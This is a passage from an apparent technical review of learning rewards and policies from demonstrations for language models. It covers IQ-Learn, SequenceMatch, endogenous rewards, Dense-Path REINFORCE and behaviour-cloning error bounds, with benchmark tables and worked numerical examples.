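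On T5, IQ-Learn brought small gains in task performance and larger gains in diversity, which the researchers measured with Self-BLEU, a score that rises when outputs are more alike. The entropy bonus was a poor substitute for IQ-Learn. Increasing the bonus's weight sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8k, and on XSUM a weight of 0.1 ruined the performance of large models trained by fine-tuning or GAIL. The researchers suggest that IQ-Learn does better because it can spread probability over complete answers, whereas the bonus treats each token separately.

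Diversity is useful when a later stage of training compares several answers to the same prompt. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, may not restore diversity lost in fine-tuning. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B playing simple games. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased a measure of diversity by 0.73 in the original model, but by only 0.09 after fine-tuning. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test whether the extra diversity from IQ-Learn improves later training.

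On PaLM 2, offline IQ-Learn outperformed fine-tuning on all three tasks, especially at low temperatures. GAIL was much harder to use. It had to start from a fine-tuned model on T5, and the researchers struggled to keep it stable on PaLM 2. A language model controls when its answer ends, so negative rewards favor stopping immediately and positive rewards favor continuing to the length limit. IQ-Learn can have a similar problem in robot tasks. Al-Hafez and colleagues addressed it by changing the value of final states, but similar changes did not help with text.

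The penalty helped most clearly on small datasets. When the researchers trained T5-base on small subsets of XSUM, ordinary fine-tuning improved at first and then got worse as the model overfitted. IQ-Learn did not get worse, and the entropy bonus could not match this result. The gains were also larger on datasets with longer answers, as expected if errors accumulate.

The English-to-German translation experiments tested seven positive values of λ, all in offline runs. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation.

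| λ | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
| 0.1 | 28.93 | 34.51 |
| 0.3 | 29.07 | 34.79 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 0.9 | 28.89 | 34.35 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

Choosing λ by validation score gives 0.5, which beats fine-tuning by 2.29 points on the test. The 3.34-point gain at λ = 0.7 is less trustworthy because we could identify that setting only from the test scores. Two more runs with λ = 0 scored 32.77 and 32.31. Their online samples should have had no effect without the penalty, so these scores suggest that chance accounts for differences of about half a point. Every positive λ beat fine-tuning by more than that.

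Adding the model's own translations did not help. With 10 or 20% online data, the settings with the best validation scores reached about 34.5 on the test set. On GSM8k, online samples barely improved T5-base's accuracy but made its answers considerably more diverse.

These results support offline IQ-Learn over ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't show that the benefit comes from accounting for future tokens. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, a little weight decay brought behaviour cloning close to the performance of a more elaborate method. Wulfmeier and colleagues report no comparison with different amounts of weight decay, so a simpler remedy for overfitting might achieve some of the same gains.

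### Mistakes that the model can't undo

Wulfmeier and colleagues used a toy problem to explain why online samples added so little accuracy. An agent has to move along a row of states to reach a goal, but 10% of the time it carries out the wrong action and may leave the row. The agent can learn to return in one version of the problem but not in the other. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so they never show how to recover from one.

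Online practice is most useful when the learner can correct its mistakes. When the agent could return, online IQ-Learn beat offline IQ-Learn by over 11% in success rate. When it couldn't, the difference was considerably smaller and within the margin of error, although the offline results varied more.

Ordinary text generation resembles the version of the toy problem without recovery, because the model can't delete a token it has written. In some tasks, though, the model can still recover from an error. A model that gives the wrong order number can correct it in the next sentence, and a model that reasons before answering can abandon a faulty calculation and start again. Online samples may therefore be more useful for long reasoning than the toy problem suggests.

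*SequenceMatch* makes mistakes reversible by adding a backspace action that deletes the previous token. Cundy and Ermon start from the IQ-Learn objective. They show the model how to use backspace by occasionally inserting a random token followed by a backspace into the training text. The method also trains on text that the model generates, including its mistakes, so it isn't offline.

*SequenceMatch* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in different number bases. Its method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and than behaviour cloning with the same inserted errors. Without inserted errors, the improvement was small because the model had no examples of backspace to learn from. The paper shows four examples in which the researchers began an answer with wrong digits. The model deleted those digits in all four, but did not always reach the right answer afterwards.

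*SequenceMatch* also tested its method on web text, using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human writing. The method scored 0.91 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.85. Fine-tuning with a backspace action scored 0.84, so the ability to delete did not improve the score without the new objective.

### The evidence for rewards is weaker

A better policy doesn't imply a better reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the rewards by summing them over each complete answer and checking whether higher totals went with higher task scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the answers in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

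| Task | Measure of quality | IQ-Learn with online samples | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

These correlations come from the online variant, in which the model's own text made up 10% of the data. The researchers found that online data were important for getting consistent correlations across all the tasks. This makes sense because the offline penalty applies only to demonstrated text, so it doesn't directly lower the reward for a bad answer the model writes itself. The table therefore isn't evidence that offline IQ-Learn recovers a good reward.

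Even the online results are modest. ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with a reference text, so a reward can correlate with them without identifying the most useful answer. On GSM8k, the correlation between reward and accuracy was only 0.17. The researchers suggest this is because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward adds up scores for every token before it.

A poor reward matters even if the policy is good. *rePIRL* (2026), which infers token-level rewards from expert trajectories, gives the example of questions that both the expert and the trained model answer badly. A developer could train on both the recovered reward and a second reward designed for those questions, to improve the weak area without losing general performance. This depends on the recovered reward being accurate for answers outside the log.

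### Conversations with customers

In a support chat, the transitions are known only until the agent sends the reply, and the log contains just one of the many messages the customer might have sent back. In an 80-token reply, 79 transitions are certain, but the first evidence of whether the reply helped comes from the last transition, which is uncertain.

This uncertainty brings back the bias in IQ-Learn's squared penalty. Suppose half of customers accept a voucher, leading to a chat with a soft value of 2, and half get angry, leading to a chat with a soft value of 0. With γ = 1, the squared penalty is too high by 1 on average. This excess pushes the two values together, even though a good reward for customer service should distinguish them.

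A learner can estimate the transitions if it simplifies the conversation enough. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied maximum-causal-entropy IRL to about 47,000 turns of conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted user messages into five categories, such as internal distress, and chatbot replies into seven, such as advice or follow-up questions. This left only 35 combinations, so they could count how often each combination led to each kind of next message.

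The method showed that when users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical support, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Overall, the IRL policy predicted unseen replies only about as well as smoothed frequencies from the log, and its advantage was mainly in rare situations. Another model predicted better by taking the chatbot's previous reply into account, which shows that the five categories leave out useful information. Chu and colleagues say their method describes how the chatbots respond but can't recover the objectives the chatbots were trained on.

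In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use what happened later in each logged conversation instead of modelling the user. Their public dataset contains 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the important information the pharmacist went on to obtain. A new question scores 1 if it targets something on that list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. The trained model must also decide whether to continue or stop, and it gets no credit for a good question if that decision is wrong.

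| Model | Training | Precisely targeted questions | Correct decisions to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reward from later turns | 41% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 13% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 11% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reward from later turns | 37% | 88% |

Questions improve greatly at both model sizes, but on the 32B model the reward hardly improves the decision to stop. The test uses the same kind of targets and grading as the training reward, so it partly measures how well training optimised for the grader.

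The researchers also deployed a 32B model, trained on a much larger dataset, in a live service that recommends medicines. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as past conversations in a service with human staff. That comparison wasn't randomised, and more purchases don't necessarily mean better advice.

This approach is offline only in the sense that training involves no new contact with patients. The model still writes several new questions for each logged situation, and reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. No patient answers these questions, so the model never trains on the conversations they would have produced. The shop could use the same approach to avoid experimenting on customers, but it would still have to sample from the model during training.

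### Logs of tool use

For agents that use software tools, the difficulty of sampling is a stronger argument for offline learning, but the other two claims are weaker. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, point out that trial actions in a live application cost money, run into usage limits and can change real data irreversibly. But simulators don't faithfully reproduce the application, and good demonstrations are scarce because current models fail at most tasks. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) adds that researchers have mainly tested methods combining expert trajectories with reinforcement learning on single-turn problems such as maths.

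*AgentBrew* learns from one batch of the model's own attempts, without knowing which succeeded. For each attempt, a language model writes a new instruction describing what the attempt actually achieved. Each action then gets credit for how much it and its result raise the probability of that instruction:

credit = log P(instruction | everything up to and including this step) − log P(instruction | earlier steps)

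Suppose an agent tries to move a customer's record, makes two failed calls and then creates a new page. The new instruction, which replaces the original one, might be to create that page. The successful call gets high credit because it makes this instruction much easier to predict, while the failed calls get little. The model is then trained by supervised fine-tuning, with each action weighted by its credit. Like a reward function, the credits separate useful actions from useless ones in a poor log, though the method doesn't infer a reward function.

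On tasks in GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL, the average success rate of Qwen3-32B rose from 9.5 to 18.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the collected attempts reached only 10.3%, and fine-tuning on just the attempts that a language model judged successful reached 12.3%. The percentages are consistent with fewer than 30 test tasks per application, so a few tasks can change them substantially. Still, the weak result for ordinary fine-tuning shows that a large log of attempts can't replace good demonstrations.

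Even expert logs can miss situations that a trained model reaches during a long task. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs, which can take up to 80 turns. They found that the situations the trained model encountered grew less like the expert's as a task went on. They then let the model begin each task, switched to the expert at a random turn, and trained on the expert's part of the successful attempts. This raised the success rate by a relative 14% for a 7B model and 13% for a 32B model, compared with training on complete expert logs.

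The benefit came from training on examples of how an expert would continue after the model's mistakes. Training on fresh attempts made entirely by the model sometimes made it much worse, even when the data included only successful attempts.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model generate the action it would take in every situation that the trained model reached. They tested the resulting agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

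| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on successful expert logs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Expert answers in situations the model reached | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the logs. Fine-tuning on them raised the 8B model's success rate by 15.7 points, and adding the expert's answers in new situations raised it another 6.4. Longer training on the logs did not close the gap. On texts that the 4B model produced itself, its divergence from the expert fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as fine-tuning continued. Getting answers in new situations requires an expert who is still available, and the shop doesn't have one.

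## Does a fine-tuned language model already contain a reward function?

Two papers from 2025 prove that a fine-tuned language model does contain a reward function, in a limited sense. Fine-tuning on demonstrations solves the same problem as IQ-Learn with its reward penalty removed, so we can read a reward from the fine-tuned model without training anything else. But the equivalence does not determine the reward for each token, and the rewards that improve models in practice differ from the one in the proofs.

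### From IQ-Learn to ordinary fine-tuning

Like Wulfmeier and colleagues, *Beyond Imitation* treats a language model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, as Q-values. With γ = 1 and no penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn's objective for one demonstrated reply is

the sum over tokens of (Q(s,a) − V(s′)) − V(prompt)

Each bracket is the implied reward for one token. Adding and subtracting V(s) inside each bracket gives

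the sum of (Q(s,a) − V(s)) + the sum of (V(s) − V(s′)) − V(prompt)

The first sum is the log-probability of the reply. In the second sum, all the values cancel except V(prompt), if a finished reply has a value of zero. The last term then removes V(prompt), leaving only the log-probability that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

For example, a two-token reply might have Q-values of 2.5 and 1.2, with soft values of 3 at the prompt, 2 after the first token and 0 after the second. The implied rewards are 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, so the objective is 0.5 + 1.2 − 3 = −1.3. The log-probabilities are 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, which also add up to −1.3.

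Adding 10 to every logit that the model computes after the first token leaves the probabilities and the objective unchanged, but the implied rewards become −9.5 and 11.2. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty that favors one of these sets of rewards over the other, so the result depends on incidental factors such as the model's starting weights. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from the same identity that pretraining builds a reward for the logical consistency of the data, but the identity holds for any text, including text that makes no sense.

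The equivalence holds in any environment, not just language. Offline IQ-Learn becomes behaviour cloning once we remove the penalty, and setting γ = 1 only makes early and late tokens count equally. Any policy cloned by maximum likelihood therefore contains a reward in this sense.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, reached the same result a few months earlier and used it to score text. They call the reward in a model's logits its endogenous reward:

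r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Summed over a complete reply, this reward is log π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt). The V(prompt) term doesn't depend on the reply, so of two replies to the same prompt, the one with the higher reward is the one the model is more likely to write.

Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward from behaviour alone, but argue that we mostly need rewards to compare replies. They prove that if the demonstrator is noisily optimal, the endogenous reward gets the probability of preferring one reply to another wrong by at most Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For an 80-token reply, the limit is 0.4 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 0.025 the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Since ε covers tokens that the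 demonstrator hardly ever uses, training on a small set of demonstrations is unlikely to make it small.

The reward was tested on RM-Bench, which contains pairs of replies, one of which is known to be better. The scoring model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares the reward with two reward models trained on preferences and with a "generative verifier", which prompts the same Qwen model to say whether a reply is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

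| Reward | All pairs | Chat | Maths | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2% | 84.7% | 56.7% | 49.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| Generative verifier | 64.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 57.8% |

This is a good result for a reward that needed no extra training, although the advantage comes mainly from chat and the accuracy on hard pairs is no better than chance. People can also adjust the reward by changing the prompt. Its accuracy on academic comparisons was 77% with instructions describing academic preferences, but only 32% with instructions for literature and art.

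However, the experiment doesn't isolate what next-token prediction teaches a model, because Qwen's developers had also trained this version on preferences. The scores also discount later tokens, which the theory doesn't. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks by 7% per token, down to a minimum of 0.03, so tokens after about the 50th barely count. With a discount, the values no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on logit levels that the training data never determined. In the two-token example, adding 10 to the later logits leaves the undiscounted total at 1.7, but with γ = 0.95 the total falls from 1.64 to 1.14.

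### What can a model learn from its own reward?

Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reward computed from a frozen copy of itself, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They support this approach with a second theorem, which bounds how far the model's return under the true reward can fall below the demonstrator's. The bound is of order H²ε for the fine-tuned model and of order Hε after reinforcement learning.

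A smaller upper bound on the shortfall doesn't prove that the shortfall itself is smaller. The comparison also leaves out entropy, which the demonstrator is assumed to value as well as reward. If we count both, the fine-tuned model's shortfall is the KL divergence between its replies and the demonstrator's, which is at most Hε before any reinforcement learning.

There is a more basic reason to doubt that the reward contains anything new. Suppose we train a policy π to maximise the average log-probability of its replies under the fine-tuned model, π_SFT, plus its own entropy. Then

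average of log π_SFT(reply) + entropy of π = −KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The right-hand side is highest when π equals π_SFT, so the best policy is the model we started with. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) calls this property coherence, and used this kind of reward for control tasks before anyone applied it to language models. Its method improves the policy through further interaction with the environment, and needs the policy to return to a fixed prior in situations outside the data. A fine-tuned language model has no built-in tendency to do this on unfamiliar text. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the 2023 method to large robot models.

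Li and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why a second round of training on the endogenous reward would achieve nothing. With a matching entropy bonus, it applies to the first round too. Any gain must therefore come from changing the objective, and the simplest change is to weaken the bonus. If we multiply the entropy by a weight w, the best policy is

π(reply) ∝ π_SFT(reply)^(1/w)

Training on the reward makes the model's most likely response even more likely. Suppose the model answers a complaint with a replacement 70% of the time, a refund 20% and a voucher 10%. With w = 0.5, the best policy offers a replacement 91% of the time, a refund 7% and a voucher 2%. With w = 0, it always offers a replacement.

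Sharpening can help when a model's wrong answers are scattered and its right answers agree, because favouring the most common answer then removes mistakes. In one example from Li and colleagues, the original maths model drifted into writing Python code and failed, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. But sharpening would also worsen a support agent's habit of sending vouchers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's biases and reward false statements that fit its training data.

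Lowering a model's sampling temperature also sharpens it and takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but the results can differ because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts 60% of replies with "I'm sorry" and then chooses evenly among six endings, but starts the other 40% with "Your replacement" and always ends them the same way. At a very low temperature, it picks "I'm sorry" and writes a reply that originally had a probability of 10%. Reinforcement learning on complete replies would find the one with 40%. Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original at a temperature of 0.6, so we don't know how much of the improvement a lower temperature would have achieved.

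### Subtracting a half-trained model

*Beyond Imitation* uses a different reward for its training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and save a copy halfway through.
2. Let the final model write new replies to the prompts in the log.
3. Give each token the reward log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s).
4. For each token, add its reward to those of all later tokens, and make the token more likely in proportion to the total. This last step is REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms.

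Computing the reward needs only the log, but the policy training is online.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public instruction dataset, and then applied their method. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' replies with those of the fine-tuned models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The table gives the win rates, where 50% would mean no improvement. "One reward at the end" uses the sum of the same token rewards but gives it only when the reply is finished.

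| Model | Dense-Path REINFORCE | One reward at the end | No halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

Dense-Path REINFORCE also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn from demonstrations, on all three sets of prompts used to measure win rates. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it raised the fine-tuned models' scores by 0.22 to 0.46 points.

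Without the halfway model, training made every model worse on Arena-Hard. The reward is then log π_final, which is never positive, so it favours stopping early. An 80-token reply with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token scores −40, while a three-token apology with an average of −2 scores −6. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probability removes this incentive because good tokens can then have positive rewards.

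Unlike potential shaping, this subtraction can also change which reply is best, because the halfway model's log-probability depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose the halfway model gives a replacement, a refund and a voucher probabilities of 72%, 20% and 8%, and the final model gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The rewards are −0.03, 0 and 0.22, so the voucher becomes the best reply, although the demonstrator used it least. The reward that works therefore measures what changed in the second half of fine-tuning, and differs from the one that the equivalence with IQ-Learn supplies.

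Training on it amounts to extrapolation. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with a penalty of weight λ the best policy is

π ∝ π_final · (π_final ÷ π_halfway)^(1/λ)

If the probabilities went from 50, 30 and 20% at the halfway point to 70, 20 and 10% at the end, setting λ to 1 moves them to 84.2, 11.5 and 4.3%. This can help if the second half of fine-tuning mostly taught the model something useful, so the choice of checkpoint matters. *Beyond Imitation* found that a checkpoint from around the middle worked best. A checkpoint from the end would give every token a reward of zero.

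Some evidence suggests that training on these rewards does more than sharpen or prolong fine-tuning. Dense-Path REINFORCE kept its advantage over the fine-tuned model at several sampling temperatures. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward, with the original pretrained model in place of the halfway copy, and tested whether longer fine-tuning would work as well. On Mistral-7B, extending fine-tuning from two passes through the data to six lowered the average benchmark score from 30.0 to 24.2, while training on the reward instead raised it to 32.4. The reward also worked on prompts from outside the demonstrations, though Zhang and colleagues warn that it generalises less well if the demonstrations are poor or the fine-tuned model has overfitted.

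Some of the improvement may be due to longer replies. In one of Zhang and colleagues' setups, Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 16.2 to 21.2%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 22.6 to 21.7%. LLaMA-3-8B showed the same pattern. *Beyond Imitation* reports plain win rates, so length might account for part of its gains too. The two papers also disagree about token-level rewards. These worked better than a single reward in Dense-Path REINFORCE, but Zhang and colleagues found that they caused problems with reply length and used one reward at the end instead.

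*Beyond Imitation* also tests whether its reward can locate a mistake. In the test problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for another five. The researchers changed the correct overtime calculation from 5 × 1.2 × 10 to 5 × 2.2 × 10. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens stayed similar. This is one example with an inserted error, but it shows the kind of detail that a score for the complete reply can't provide.

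### Does an accurate policy guarantee an accurate reward?

*Beyond Imitation* presents a theorem to justify using a reward from a fine-tuned model. It concerns the maximum-entropy contest between a reward and a policy, with a penalty ψ(r) on the reward:

error in the reward ≤ (1/μ) · distance between ρ_π and ρ_demo

Here μ measures how sharply the penalty curves. The proof needs μ to be greater than zero, but fine-tuning matches IQ-Learn only when there is no penalty, which makes μ zero and the limit infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned model that imitates well also has a good reward.

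The proof has another problem. It assumes that the policy matches the demonstrator exactly at the solution of the contest. For a fixed policy, the best reward under a squared penalty, ψ(r) = μr²/2, is

r(s,a) = (ρ_demo(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) ÷ μ

If the two distributions match, this reward is zero everywhere. The entropy term then makes a completely random policy optimal, so the match is possible only if the demonstrator also acts completely at random. With a real demonstrator, the penalty prevents an exact match, as in the earlier example where IQ-Learn's policy spread its choices more evenly than the agent did.

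We can repair the theorem by measuring the distance to the policy at the solution instead of to the demonstrator. But the repaired version still compares one penalised reward with another, so it doesn't show whether log π_SFT is close to the demonstrator's true reward.

*Beyond Imitation* gives a separate guarantee for training on an imperfect reward. The true return rises by at least the rise in the learned return minus twice the number of tokens times the largest error in any token's reward. With 80 tokens and an error of 0.1, the learned return must rise by more than 16 to guarantee any real improvement. We can't measure the error because we don't know the true reward.

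### A preference for trivial text

If training on log π_SFT mainly sharpens a model, its writing should become more predictable. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found this effect and called it triviality bias. They prove that the policy that maximises log π_SFT without an entropy bonus always chooses the most probable token in each context.

One test of whether the endogenous reward is higher for good writing used three language models to pick out exceptional sentences from 10,000 generated texts. The reward averaged −1.11 per token for these sentences and −1.08 for ordinary ones, so it was slightly higher for the ordinary sentences. This is probably because exceptional sentences contain words that are hard to predict.

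Their correction uses the model before fine-tuning, π_base:

r = log π_SFT + k · (1 − π_SFT)^λ · log(π_SFT ÷ π_base)

The log-ratio raises the reward for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the middle factor keeps the correction close to zero for tokens that are already nearly certain. With k = λ = 1, a token whose probability rose from 80 to 90% gains only 0.01, while one that rose from 5 to 20% gains 1.11, which raises its reward from −1.61 to −0.50. With the correction, exceptional sentences scored −0.80 and ordinary ones −0.93.

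Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on writing samples and then trained it with each reward. They also fine-tuned a Qwen maths model and did the same.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Endogenous reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts (LongBench-Write) | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Open questions (HelloBench) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Literature and arts (WritingBench) | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
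| Maths, average of six benchmarks | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

Training with the uncorrected reward still beat fine-tuning in eight of the nine writing tests, which supports the defenders' view that a model's own probabilities are a useful training signal. However, the writing was judged by language models, which may also favor predictable text, as the reward does.

When Wang and colleagues removed log π_SFT and kept only the weighted log-ratio, the model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all nine writing tests. But in *Beyond Imitation*, log π_SFT failed on its own and a log-ratio succeeded. Differences in set-up may explain this. Wang and colleagues average the reward over the tokens of a reply, so the policy gains nothing by stopping early. They also compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning instead of a halfway copy, and include the demonstrated reply among the samples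 that the policy has to compete with. These choices decide whether training works, but the equivalence between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn gives no reason to prefer any of them.

### Why wording matters so much

Even a reward that improves a model in training may fail on text that it hasn't seen. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of getting a reward from a language model. An implicit reward model uses its log-probabilities:

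r(reply) = β · log(π(reply | prompt) ÷ π_ref(reply | prompt))

An explicit reward model instead uses one extra layer to convert the network's internal representation of the complete reply into a score. The researchers trained both on the same preference comparisons with the same loss, starting from the same models.

In a controlled test, the training replies agreed or disagreed with a statement, and the reward had to favour agreement. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

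Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes the two rewards. An explicit model's internal representations tend to be similar for replies with similar meanings, so raising the score of one raises the others. In an implicit model, raising the probability of one token can lower that of another with nearly the same meaning. For example, training that makes "refund" more likely after "I can offer you a" may make "reimbursement" less likely. In a simplified setting with one-token replies and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit model's accuracy on tokens missing from the training data stays at exactly 50%, while an explicit model can do much better.

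They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for maths. "New wording" includes paraphrases and translations for chat, and a different set of answers for RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
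| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These implicit models learned from comparisons, so the results don't directly measure a reward from fine-tuning on demonstrations. But Dense-Path REINFORCE uses the same log-ratio, and fine-tuning also raises the probability of particular tokens at the expense of their synonyms. A reward from the shop's chats could therefore give a good reply a lower score because the agent would have phrased it differently. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) adds that a small change in wording creates a new state in the token-level decision process, so any reward learned from a finite dataset has to extrapolate to it.

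The results also give some support to implicit rewards, which did better than explicit ones when the models had trained on chat and were tested on maths or code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They also refute a common objection, that an implicit reward can only recognise answers the model can write. They trained models to judge whether a path through a network visits every point once and returns to its start. On new examples, the implicit models picked the valid path 99.3% of the time but never wrote one themselves. A language model's probabilities can therefore contain knowledge that doesn't show in the text it writes, but in this experiment the model learned it from wrong answers labelled as wrong, which a log of demonstrations doesn't provide.

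## What does sampling from the model add to a fixed set of demonstrations?

A log of demonstrations contains no wrong answers, but a developer can sample replies from the language model during training, treat them as worse than the demonstrated ones, and use the contrast as a reward. The samples carry no new information about what the demonstrator wanted, so it isn't obvious why this should work better than fine-tuning on the log alone. One possible reason is that the model trains on text that contains its own mistakes. Another is that a reward may be easier to learn than a policy.

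### How errors build up

The standard case against cloning goes back to a 2010 analysis by Ross and Bagnell. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give its conclusion, leaving out a constant, as

shortfall in return ≤ R · H · ε

H is the number of steps, R is the highest possible total reward, and ε is the clone's average error rate per step in states the demonstrator visits. If each step can earn at most 1 point, R equals H, so the possible shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps.

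Suppose a clone picks a wrong token 0.1% of the time. Each token earns 1 point until the first wrong one, and that token and all later ones earn nothing. An 80-token reply then loses 3.2 points on average and a 160-token reply loses 12.2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the clone instead lost 1 point per mistake and then recovered, the average losses would be 0.08 and 0.16.

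DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, teaches this kind of recovery by collecting the expert's answers in states that the learner reached. Li, Qiang and colleagues did the same for software bugs.

Foster and colleagues prove that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without any such help. Their result covers cloning with the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies,

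shortfall in return ≤ 8R · log(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length H doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 chats, each worth between 0 and 1 point in total, the shortfall is at most 0.085 points with 95% probability, whether the replies have 80 tokens or 8,000. If every token can earn a point, R grows with the length, but the bound then grows only in proportion to the length and not to its square.

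The proof uses whole replies instead of single tokens. Until the clone first departs from the demonstrator, both have written the same text, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is writing. The shortfall is at most R times that chance. Maximum likelihood keeps the chance small however long the demonstrations are, because longer ones contain more evidence about the same policy. The example fixed the clone's error rate at 0.1%, but training on the same number of longer replies would reduce its errors per token.

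This guarantee requires that one of the candidate policies match the demonstrator exactly, that the demonstrator always act the same way in the same state, and that the same parameters govern every step, as they do in a language model. Human writers vary, which weakens the guarantee. Halving the shortfall can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and if every token can earn a point, the number needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that consults the expert during training.

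No network reproduces a human writer exactly, and the remaining error can grow with sequence length, depending on how we measure the mismatch. In the experiments, the imitator always had the same architecture as the expert. Its shortfall relative to the expert didn't grow with length on a walking robot or an Atari game, but did on a text task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

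Consulting an expert can still help on some problems. For example, the support agent might open chats in many complicated ways but always follow with the same simple offer. A cloned policy has to learn the openings from the log, while a learner that can open clumsily and then ask the agent what to do next needs to learn only the offer. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem of this kind in which the online learner needs a handful of episodes and the offline learner needs arbitrarily many.

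Sampling from a language model provides less information than querying the expert, because nobody says what the expert would have done next. But Foster and colleagues point to other work in which learners that know the transitions, or can act without the expert present, also get better guarantees for long sequences. The transitions of text are known, so the theory allows for the possibility that samples alone help.

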